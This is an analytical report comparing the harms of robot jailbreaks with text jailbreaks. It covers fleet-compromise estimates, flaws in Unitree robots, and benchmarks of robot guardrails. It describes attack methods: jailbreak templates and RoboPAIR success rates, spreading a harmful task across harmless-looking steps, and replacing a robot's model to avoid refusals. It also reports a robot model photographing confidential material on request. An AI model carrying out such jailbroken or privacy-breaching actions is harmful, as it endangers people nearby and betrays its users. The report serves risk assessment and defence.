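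A reasonable estimate is therefore that traceability reduces attacks by people using their own robots by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent and does not reduce hijackings from abroad. In the earlier example of a leaked pathogen recipe, the expected deaths varied a millionfold across plausible guesses about the chance of success, so even halving the number of robot attacks would rarely change which kind of jailbreak looks more dangerous.

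## When would robot risk overtake text risk?

Robot jailbreaks could overtake text jailbreaks in injuries per year long before they match them in worst-case deaths. Injuries increase with the number of robots in use, but no fleet of today's robots could kill as many people as a pandemic. Robots would be most likely to reach that scale by helping someone make a biological weapon, in which case the text and robot jailbreaks would be parts of the same attack.

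### Injuries, expected deaths and the worst case

If one robot in 10,000 injured somebody each year because of a jailbreak, a million robots would cause 100 such injuries a year. It would be unclear whether robots had then overtaken text jailbreaks in the number of injuries caused, because investigators have rarely established what a chatbot's answers contributed to an attack.

Large attacks matter more for expected deaths and the worst case. One robot can harm only the people near it, so the obvious way for robot risk to rise on both measures is an attacker compromising a whole fleet at once.

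### What one fleet compromise could do

A simple formula gives the deaths from one fleet compromise:

> **Deaths = robots in service × share reached × chance that each robot reached causes serious harm × deaths per harmful robot**

The values in this example are invented. If an attack reached 10 per cent of one million robots, each robot reached had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious harm, and each harmful robot caused an average of 0.1 deaths, 100 people would die. That would exceed the 50-casualty threshold in the California and New York laws if the deaths counted as a single incident. With the other values unchanged, a million deaths would take ten billion robots, which is more than one for every person alive.

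The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input | Low | Starting value | High | Deaths, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in service | 20,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 2 to 10,000 |
| Share reached | 0.1% | 10% | 100% | 1 to 1,000 |
| Chance of serious harm | 0.01% | 1% | 100% | 1 to 10,000 |
| Deaths per harmful robot | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 to 100,000 |

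A tenfold change in any input changes the number of deaths tenfold, so each input's importance depends on how far it can move. The share reached and the chance of harm can't exceed 100 per cent. Even if both reached that limit, a million robots averaging 0.1 deaths each would kill 100,000 people. To kill a million, they would have to average one death each.

The number of deaths per harmful robot therefore matters most for the worst case. That number depends on the kind of machine and what it can reach. The high value in the table is extreme because it assumes that every harmful robot kills slightly more people than the truck in Nice did. A more moderate value is 1.8, the average for vehicle rammings. At that rate, a million driverless cars would cause 1,800 deaths, close to the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

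The chance of serious harm is the least certain input. Many robots would be switched off, in storage or in empty rooms, and owners would unplug theirs once they heard about the first attacks. The attacker would also have to steer the robots, and the 100,000 in the starting example are far more than a group could drive by hand. A robot foundation model could remove that limit, because the attacker could send one instruction to every machine and let each find its own target. The model might refuse. A jailbreak could get past the refusal, but an attacker with full control of the robots could instead replace the model with one that doesn't refuse.

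### How often it would have to happen

The formula gives the deaths from one compromise, not the expected deaths per year. The next table compares a compromise that kills 100 people with a deliberate pandemic that kills 3.5 million, the number Covid-19 killed in its first 72 weeks.

| Text jailbreaks raise the yearly chance of the pandemic by | Added expected deaths per year | Fleet compromises needed to match |
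|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,500 | 35 a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 | One every 3 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.35 | One every 290 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0035 | One every 29,000 years |

Someone who believes the last row could reasonably say that robots will overtake text as soon as large fleets exist, while someone who believes the first row would need to see a fleet attack every ten days before agreeing. Their disagreement is about biological weapons, so better data about robots can't settle it.

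### Two flaws in Unitree robots

Security researchers have found flaws that could let one attack spread through a fleet, though nobody has shown this on a large scale. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in how several Unitree robots set up their wireless connection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gives an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

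The two researchers call the flaw "wormable". A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, so an infected robot could look for others nearby and take them over without help. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, which shows that an attacker can control one robot but not that a worm can spread to others.

Shared software makes a worm plausible. Every G1 uses the same built-in encryption key, as Help Net Security reports, so breaking one robot's protection breaks it for all of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, states that all Unitree models run software derived from one codebase. A single flaw could therefore affect both humanoids and robot dogs.

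In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a newer set of flaws in the G1 EDU, the version sold for research and teaching. He reproduced them on four robots, according to the Russian security magazine Хакер. He also showed that a compromised robot could automatically attack another, but tested this on only two robots in the same room. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, concludes that it remains unclear how far such an attack would spread in the real world. Laflamme says an attacker could turn off collision detection and other safety checks, which would make the robot more dangerous to people nearby.

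UniPwn and UniBLEed are ordinary security flaws, not jailbreaks. If attackers can take over fleets through such flaws, jailbreaks add only the harm that the model lets them do with the robots afterwards.

Unitree handled the newer flaws better than the earlier ones. With the earlier flaws, it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre two months after first contact, and did not announce that it had finished most of the fixes until they had gone public. With UniBLEed, it fixed a flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. But owners may still be exposed, because The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any released version of the robot's own software fixes the flaws.

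### From one room to a whole fleet

A Bluetooth worm can spread only where robots are close together, so a robot alone in a house infects no others. As with a disease, the outbreak dies out unless each infected robot infects more than one other on average.

But some sites now have many robots. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, a Chinese news report from December. The Unitree flaws aren't known to affect AgiBot's robots. If a similar flaw let a worm reach all 1,000, and the other starting values stayed the same, the expected number of deaths would be one.

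An attack over the internet could reach robots at any distance. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that as fleets grow, a single compromised model or update channel affects many robots at once. Alias Robotics installed an AI hacking tool on a G1, and the tool found ways to interfere with the robot's software updates. It also prepared attacks, but these were not carried out for ethical reasons. This is some evidence that the update channel is weak, though nobody has shown that an attacker could push a harmful update to every G1.

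The manufacturer already has a channel of this kind, and a government that controlled or hacked the manufacturer might have one too. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned new models of foreign humanoids and robot dogs. The ban was based on a security finding that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots", quoted in *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, 2026). The ban doesn't cover models already in use, although the FCC can revoke earlier approvals (The Straits Times, *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*).

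The ban shows that officials take the risk of a fleet takeover seriously, but it is weak evidence that one is likely. Kim Tae-hwang, a trade professor quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path*, thinks the ban's main aim is probably to close the technology gap with China and protect American industry.

### How large the fleets are

Estimates of how many humanoids manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a fourth. The full-year forecasts are from Counterpoint Research, in *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, and the research firm Smart Analytics Global, as reported by GDN Online. Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade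 Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* gives Counterpoint's figures for robot dogs.

| Robots counted | Who counted | First half of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, worldwide | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | About 60,000 |
| Humanoids, worldwide | Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
| Humanoids, Chinese companies only | A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 | Not given |
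| Humanoids, Chinese companies only | A second Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 | Not given |
| Robot dogs, worldwide | Counterpoint | About 35,000 | Over 90,000 |

The firms may define humanoids differently, for example by including or excluding robots on wheels. Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, which brought its total for the year to over 38,000.

The size of one manufacturer's fleet is more relevant, because a flaw usually affects robots that share software. Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). With the other starting values unchanged, an attack on that fleet would kill about two people. If the attack reached every robot instead of a tenth of them, it would kill 18. Unitree also sold about 13,000 robot dogs in the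 first half of the year, 37 per cent of all those shipped. UniPwn affected some of those models too.

Smart Analytics Global expects yearly humanoid shipments to reach half a million by 2030. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year from 60,000 in 2026, companies will have shipped about 1.1 million humanoids in those five years. If nobody scraps a robot, a manufacturer with a quarter of the market, roughly what AgiBot and Unitree each had in the third quarter of 2026, would have a fleet of about 280,000. At the starting values, a compromise of that fleet would kill 28 people. A shared fleet of a million humanoids therefore seems unlikely before the early 2030s, unless several manufacturers adopt the same robot foundation model and a flaw in the model affects all of them.

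Where the robots work also affects the chance of harm. IDC (2026), a market research company, found that over 85 per cent of humanoid deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. Robots in a theme park are near far more people than those in a research laboratory, so the chance of harm could rise even if the robots stay the same.

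### Robots that can do laboratory work

The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that a capable robot could gather the parts for a weapon, assemble it and place it in a crowded area without any human help. If so, robots could do the steps that a chatbot can't, and deaths per harmful robot would no longer depend on how hard the robot can hit. The institute concedes that today's robots can't do this, but it expects that to change soon because investors are putting billions of dollars into general-purpose robots.

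Current results support the concession. *InternW0* (2026) tested robot models on real equipment, including a hand with 20 movable joints that had to use a pipette. Fast-WAM, a comparison model, succeeded in 66.7 per cent of attempts to sort tubes by colour. On average, it got through only 18.7 per cent of the pipetting task and 10.7 per cent of a set of chemistry steps. The new model, InternW0, did much better, so these are not the best results available. But *Pipette* (2026), a simulated test for laboratory robots, still includes tasks as basic as lifting a test tube without tipping it over.

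Purpose-built laboratory systems are further ahead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a two-armed system that writes its own procedures, checks for errors and grows cells about as well as people do by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 biological experiments in a *cloud laboratory*, where customers control automated equipment remotely. Turner, of the University of Virginia, cites this as evidence that AI's ability to run experiments is improving faster than oversight is adapting.

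An automated laboratory can repeat one kind of procedure thousands of times on equipment that engineers have set up for it, but that doesn't mean it can do any experiment. Making a weapon would involve many different procedures, and some would go wrong in ways nobody had planned for. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says people remain essential for overseeing and carrying out the work, though it also warns that partial automation may spread skills whose scarcity used to be a barrier to weapons development.

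Companies that own cloud laboratories can also check what customers order. An attacker could design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another, so *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) discusses proposals to verify customers' identities and set up a security consortium for these laboratories. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests having a separate AI system screen each request for DNA or other materials, but adds that this may not be enough if people can send the same request to unregulated equipment elsewhere. The risk would therefore rise most if anyone could buy a robot as capable as a professional automated laboratory.

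Such a robot would add little if Brent and McKelvey are right that amateurs can already overcome a lack of tacit knowledge. But very few novices completed the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, so a robot could help them a lot. A robot could also replace accomplices, who might otherwise go to the police.

### When text and robots work together

A skilled laboratory robot would combine the two risks, because it would do the physical work for a plan supplied by the text. Together, the text and the robot can add much more risk than the sum of what each adds alone.

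In this invented example, an attacker without AI has a 1 in 10 chance of making a workable plan, a 1 in 100 chance of doing the laboratory work and a 1 in 50 chance of completing everything else. A text jailbreak raises the chance of a workable plan to 1 in 2. A robot raises the chance of doing the laboratory work to 1 in 10.

| What the attacker has | Expected successes per 50,000 attempts | Added |
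|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | |
| Text jailbreak | 5 | 4 |
| Laboratory robot | 10 | 9 |
| Both | 50 | 49 |

Separately, the text jailbreak and the robot add a total of 13 expected successes, but together they add 49. The other 36 require both, so it makes little sense to ask which caused more harm. Blocking either one would prevent most of the successes, because the expected number would fall from 50 to 10 without the text jailbreak and to 5 without the robot.

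One AI system could eventually do both jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says agents may increasingly coordinate whole biological projects, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation. An attacker might then need only one jailbreak. But many laboratory machines run the instructions they receive and have no model that could refuse them, so an attacker who owned the equipment might need to jailbreak only the planner.

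### Power stations, mines and weapons

A robot near dangerous equipment could cause more deaths than it could by its own strength. Medium and large robot dogs made up about a fifth of shipments in the first half of 2026, or roughly 7,000 machines, and are mainly used to inspect sites such as industrial plants, power facilities and mines. Manufacturers can fit them with robotic arms or laser cutters. Counterpoint expects industrial inspection and security patrols to make up about 60 per cent of robot-dog use by 2030.

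Most inspection robots carry cameras and gas detectors, which can't open a valve. To cause a disaster, an attacker would need a robot that could operate or damage something important, and the site's other safety systems would also have to fail. Even then, the robot would add to the risk only if it let him do more harm than he could by attacking the site's computers directly. Alias Robotics found that a hacked G1 could serve as a base for attacking other systems on the same network, so the robot may be more useful to him for reaching those computers than for physically handling equipment.

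Weapons would raise the deaths per robot more directly. Suppose an army has 1,000 armed robots, an attack reaches 10 per cent of them, and half of those reached cause serious harm, killing five people each. The attack would kill 250 people, more than twice as many as in the starting example with a million unarmed robots. Armies presumably protect armed robots better than shops protect humanoid guides. If the attack reached only 1 per cent of the armed robots, it would kill 25 people.

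Little public evidence exists on how close robot risk is to overtaking text risk. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, have tested a Go2, one of the models affected by UniPwn. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* reports that the trial covered armed sieges and building searches, and that China's army also uses Unitree robots. A robot used to look around a building during a siege isn't necessarily armed, so these reports are better evidence of where the robots are used than of how many people they could kill.

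### Making text less dangerous

Robot risk could also overtake text risk because text risk fell. Suppose text jailbreaks add 35 expected deaths a year and robot jailbreaks add 5. If better safeguards cut the text figure to 3.5, robots would become the larger risk even though total expected deaths had fallen from 40 to 8.5 a year.

Those safeguards could work at several points. Developers can improve classifiers and account monitoring, although neither protects an open-weight model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would stop some attackers regardless of which model they used.

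AI could also weaken DNA screening. Many screening systems compare an order with known dangerous sequences, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that a newly designed threat would not match any of them. An attacker might also make the DNA instead of ordering it. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) describes a RAND evaluation of whether AI agents can help people obtain DNA from a benchtop synthesiser, a machine small enough for an ordinary laboratory. If people can make DNA themselves, screening has to be built into the machine as well as the ordering process.

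The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing technology. On that view, better DNA screening would lower the risk from both text and laboratory robots. It would not reduce the risk of a hijacked robot hitting people, so that kind of attack would become the larger part of the remaining risk sooner.

### Signs to watch

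The thresholds in the last column are judgements, and reaching one would be a reason to redo the comparison.

| Sign | Latest evidence | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one shared fleet | About 18,000 Unitree humanoids built by August 2026, plus robot dogs | Several hundred thousand robots that accept the same remote update |
| Spread of a flaw | Two robots in one room | Spread across a whole site, or a takeover through the internet |
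| Speed of repair | Cloud flaw fixed in about two months, no confirmed fix for the robot's own software | Serious flaws still open on most robots a year after disclosure |
| Laboratory skill | 18.7% average progress at pipetting for one comparison model | A robot on general sale that lets novices finish laboratory work they otherwise could not |
| Dangerous access | Robot dogs inspect power facilities and mines | Robots that can operate critical controls or fire weapons over a poorly protected network |
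| Injuries | No published police investigation of an attack with a jailbroken robot | Several injuries in different places from the same attack |
| Help from text | No overall gain on the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial | A clear gain in a new trial, which would delay overtaking |

Sales figures are the easiest of these to follow but among the least informative. For example, City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that an AgiBot spin-off has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands, but a hand with many joints may still be unable to use a pipette.

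Researchers could repeat the 2025 laboratory study, using the same harmless virus, and give some of the novices a general-purpose robot as well as a chatbot. If the robot helped many more of them finish the core tasks, that would be stronger evidence of a new catastrophic risk than even large sales of humanoids to theme parks.

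## How much safety effort do robot jailbreaks deserve?

Robot jailbreaks deserve a small share of new safety effort for now, starting with physical limits that a robot's language model can't switch off. Text jailbreaks probably add more risk, but some new funding should still go to robot jailbreaks, because a smaller problem that few people have worked on may be cheaper to reduce.

Suppose text jailbreaks add 35 expected deaths a year and robot jailbreaks add 5. Suppose also that another million dollars would cut the text risk by 1 per cent or the robot risk by 10 per cent. The money would prevent 0.5 expected deaths a year if spent on robots and 0.35 if spent on text, even though text jailbreaks add seven times as many deaths. After a few million dollars, the easy improvements to robots would run out, and text might become the better choice.

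### What the companies' frameworks cover

AI developers put a lot of work into countering text jailbreaks. They run classifiers, monitor accounts and help pay for trials with novices. They also publish frameworks listing the severe risks they test for, but OpenAI's and Google's frameworks have no separate category for robots.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the first three of these, as well as AI that does AI research and AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

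Some robot harms could still fall under these headings. OpenAI's highest tier for weapons includes a model that can make a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. That would cover a skilled laboratory robot. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous acts that would be murder or assault if a person did them, but a robot that obeys an attacker's order may not count as autonomous.

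A missing category matters because the frameworks can delay a release. If a Google model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must judge that its safeguards reduce the risk enough before releasing the model to the public. The framework has no such test for a model that someone could jailbreak to make a robot arm hit people.

Leaving robots out may be reasonable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. A robot attack is plausible and can be instantaneous. But one robot can't cause harm that OpenAI would call severe, and a car can already do most of the harm a robot could. A large fleet that accepts the same remote update would come much closer to meeting all five criteria.

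Google also works on robot safety outside its frontier framework. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists robotics among the new kinds of product whose risks the company studies. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes three sets of safeguards for robots that run on Gemini: semantic, physical and operational. The company compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices should cover. This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses, and a jailbreak that could also switch off collision avoidance would defeat two of them at once.

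### Does safety funding round to zero?

The Physical AI Safety Institute calculates that companies had raised over $18.7 billion for physical AI by mid-2026. It says that, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of physical AI models "rounds to zero". It knows of no gap this lopsided elsewhere in frontier AI. The institute is asking for donations, so it has an interest in making the gap look large.

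The two figures also measure different things. The $18.7 billion is all the money the companies have raised, including $1.23 billion for World Labs, whose models have several uses besides robotics. The safety figure counts only money set aside for safety research. If a robot maker pays engineers to stop its robot arms from hitting people, the money for their salaries is counted in the first figure but not the second.

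Some dedicated funding exists. SAFRON, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA, supported both *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science Robotics*. The article's other supporters include the US National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026).

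These grants show that the total is not zero, but they probably don't narrow the gap much. Even if all such grants came to $50 million, that would be about 0.3 per cent of what the companies have raised. The ratio alone can't show whether the gap is a mistake, since funders may neglect a problem because they have overlooked it or because it is small.

### Why a refusal may not transfer to a robot

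Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Science Robotics* that robots need their own safeguards because the same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on the situation. George Pappas, the article's senior author, gives the example that a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Barez (2026), a co-author of the article, makes the same point in *AI robots can go rogue*. He contrasts robots with chatbots, which should refuse to give a bomb recipe no matter who asks.

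The Physical AI Safety Institute cites an experiment that supports this argument, in which Claude was steering a robot and, when asked, photographed confidential material and gave the user the picture. According to the institute, the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

The contrast with chatbots is real but easy to overstate. Chatbots need to understand context too, because a question about growing a virus can come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Chatbot classifiers already block some legitimate scientists. A chatbot also usually can't tell what its user plans to do with an answer, whereas a robot's cameras can at least show who is standing in front of it.

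According to GRASP Lab, the article recommends that developers give robots clearer written rules, put safety checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement, and train models on data about which actions are safe in which situations. The article makes a good case that chatbot safeguards won't be enough, but it doesn't show how many people jailbroken robots would hurt. Someone could accept all of it and still think that additional funding should go to biosecurity.

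### Why robots might not need outside help

The opposing argument is that robot jailbreaks deserve less effort because their worst-case harm is smaller. If money and skilled people are scarce, they should go to preventing harms that could kill millions, and no robot on sale could do close to that much damage. The argument also holds for expected harm, since even a small increase in the chance of a pandemic can outweigh many robot attacks.

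Robot makers also have their own reasons to prevent injuries, since a company whose robots hurt customers faces lawsuits, recalls and lost sales. The Physical AI Safety Institute accepts part of this argument. It says robots that fail as often as today's models do in tests would not sell, so companies will have to fix ordinary failures anyway.

A company has much less financial reason to prevent a pandemic that begins with its chatbot's advice. Most victims would never have used the product, investigators might never trace the attack to the chatbot, and the damages would be far more than any company could pay. Public and charitable money may therefore do more good if it is spent on preventing text jailbreaks rather than robot jailbreaks.

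Companies have less commercial reason to prevent jailbreaks than to prevent ordinary accidents. Buyers soon notice if a robot keeps bumping into furniture, but they can't tell in the shop how easily someone could talk it into hitting a person. The law may not make up for this. Barez points out that nobody has tested how product liability applies to these robots, and that the blame could fall on the user, the robot's manufacturer or the developer of the model. Until regulators decide, he expects companies to favour a quick launch over careful engineering.

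A reasonable compromise is to make robot companies pay for most of the protection. A rule that made them liable for harm, or required basic limits on their robots before sale, would cost a government far less than paying for the engineering.

### How well robot guardrails work

A *guardrail* is a separate check that can stop or change what a model tries to do. RoboGuard, a guardrail developed by Ravichandran and colleagues, checks each plan before the robot carries it out.

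The robot's designer first gives RoboGuard general rules, such as not harming people. A second language model then reads those rules alongside the robot's current map and writes specific restrictions, such as staying out of an area where somebody is standing. It writes them in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. The attacker's words never reach this model, so they can't make it ignore the rules. A conventional program translates the robot's plan into temporal logic too and checks it against the restrictions. If the plan breaks a restriction, RoboGuard substitutes a safe plan.

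Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan will always obey the restrictions. They can't prove that the restrictions are the right ones, and the failures happened when they weren't. In some tests, for example, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

They used 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 attempts per attack. The planner was GPT-4o.

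| Attack in simulation | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to RoboGuard's internal workings | Not measured | 5.2% |

On a real Jackal, the wheeled robot from the 2024 experiments, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. The robot still completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard. Zero successes in 35 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8 per cent, and the attempts were variations on only seven requests.

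In one real-world test, the attacker told the robot to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let it explore at first because its map contained no people. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a restriction and stopped it from approaching. This is the sensitivity to context that the *Science Robotics* article recommends. It depends on an accurate map, so RoboGuard can't protect anyone the robot's cameras miss.

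### An independent comparison

RoboGuard's developers, who had also helped create RoboPAIR, tested the guardrail themselves. It did less well in an independent test by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, which compared six guardrails in a simulated household. The test used 300 harmful instructions, five kinds of attack and 300 safe tasks, with two models as the robot's planner.

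In the table, harm is the share of attacks that ended in the harmful result. The Llama Guard and EMBGuard figures are for the versions that read only the text of the instruction, before the robot starts planning.

| Guardrail | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Safe tasks wrongly blocked, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Time taken on safe tasks, GPT-4o (no guardrail = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | None | 1 |
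| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% | 1.0 |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 1.0 |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 2.7 |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 4.5 |

Every guardrail reduced harm, but RoboSafe, which reduced it most, made the robot nearly useless. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe blocked 91 per cent of the safe tasks, and the share of safe tasks the robot completed was only 11 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without a guardrail. Harm reduction alone is therefore not enough to judge a guardrail, because a robot that never moved would reduce harm even more.

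RoboGuard cut harm by about half, far less than in its developers' tests. This may be because the Jackal robot in those tests mostly moved around and inspected things, so a few rules about people, privacy and hazardous areas covered most of the danger. There are many more ways to do harm in a kitchen, such as starting a fire.

The benchmark's figures for RoboGuard are also hard to reconcile. With GPT-4o, RoboGuard reportedly intervened in only 18 per cent of attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this reduction to RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again. If so, their count of interventions must omit some plans that RoboGuard changed.

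Llama Guard came first in the overall ranking, which gives equal weight to five measures of safety, usefulness and speed. Someone worried mainly about injuries would weight them differently. Still, with GPT-4o, this general-purpose classifier left almost exactly as much harm as EMBGuard, which researchers designed for robots. Some chatbot safeguards evidently transfer to robots, although about one attack in five still ended in harm.

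Llama Guard performed worse when it was given the robot's camera image, and harm with GPT-4o rose from 20.1 to 28.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary household scene makes a harmful instruction look innocent. Robots may need context to act safely, but current guardrails can't always use it.

### Harm hidden in a long plan

An attacker can also spread a harmful task over many harmless-looking steps. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry it to a table, do several other chores and then serve coffee in the same cup. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such plans by having a language model judge each step while keeping a record of what had happened to every relevant object.

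Checking plans step by step helped weaker models, which had missed many harmful plans when they read each plan all at once. Phi-4, for example, had caught only about half of them. But checking step by step made stronger models raise too many false alarms. Grok-3-mini caught about 95 per cent of harmful plans with either method, while the share of its alarms that were false rose from 7 to 31 per cent. Some models flagged a robot for walking towards a rubbish bin.

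False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is an attack, and a guardrail catches 95 per cent of attacks but also blocks 3 per cent of harmless plans. It would raise about 300 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the owner would probably turn it off.

### Limits outside the model

A speed limit in the motor controller applies to every command, whether it came from a jailbreak, a software fault or the owner, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Halving the top speed of Unitree's G1 humanoid would cut its kinetic energy at that speed from 70 joules to about 18.

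Such limits can work with robot foundation models too. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) describes a final layer that keeps the robot's movements within fixed constraints. The layer worked with several existing models and had only a small effect on task performance. An expert still has to write the constraints for each robot and job.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes the general argument for checks outside the model. Better training can make a model refuse more often, but without outside checks, nothing stops its decision from reaching the motors when it fails to refuse. Barez wants zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake.

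These limits reduce some harms much more than others. A slow robot can still pour boiling water on someone or bring a patient the wrong medicine. The real arm in the Blindfold experiment completed most of its harmful orders despite its safe mode. The limits must also be outside the model's control, unlike the Go2's obstacle avoidance. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a paper on voice-controlled robot arms, reviews earlier guardrails and concludes that checking decisions is not enough by itself and that robots need several overlapping protections.

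Manufacturers should therefore install hard limits first, then add guardrails for harms that depend on context. The limits would be worth having even if nobody jailbroke a robot, since they also make ordinary accidents less severe.

### Work that helps with both

Some safety work reduces both risks, so it is a good choice for anyone unsure which is larger. Better classifiers are one example, as Llama Guard's results suggest. Independent tests that report false alarms as well as blocked attacks would help both chatbot companies and robot makers. Checks on who can use automated laboratories would protect against an attacker who gets a plan from a chatbot and has machines carry it out.

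Chatbot developers can also borrow safety ideas from robotics. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that roboticists rarely assume a learned system will always behave correctly, so they add layers that step in before it reaches an unsafe state. Chatbot developers rely more on training, which improves average behaviour but doesn't guarantee protection against a new attack.

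The two fields can share only so much. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects many robots to run their models on board, to avoid delays and lost connections. The developer then can't monitor requests as it would on its own servers, and an attacker may be able to retrain the model, as with an open-weight chatbot. But unlike a downloaded chatbot, a robot can have a safeguard that survives retraining, such as a speed limit.

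### Three ways to divide the effort

Suppose a funder has ten units of effort to divide between text and robots, and text jailbreaks add 35 expected deaths a year. The invented returns below assume that robot safety has some easy early gains. The benchmark weakly supports this, since simple guardrails halved harm but reducing it much further greatly reduced usefulness.

| Effort | Reduction in harm |
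|---|---|
| Eight units on text | 17% |
| Ten units on text | 20% |
| Two units on robots | 40% |
| Ten units on robots | 60% |

The next table shows how many expected deaths each division of safety effort would prevent in a year. With slow progress, most robots stay in shows and laboratories. With fast progress, an attack on a large fleet kills 100 people about once every three years.

| Robot progress | Deaths added by robot jailbreaks | All ten on text | Eight on text, two on robots | All ten on robots |
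|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Steady | 5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Fast | 35 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |

Spending eight units of effort on text and two on robots is the most robust choice. It never leads to more than about one more death a year than the best choice, while putting everything on text leads to 14 more if robots progress fast, and putting everything on robots leads to more than 6 more if they progress slowly. Moving two units from text to robots reduces total deaths whenever robot jailbreaks add more than about 2.6 deaths a year, or 7.5 per cent of what text jailbreaks add.

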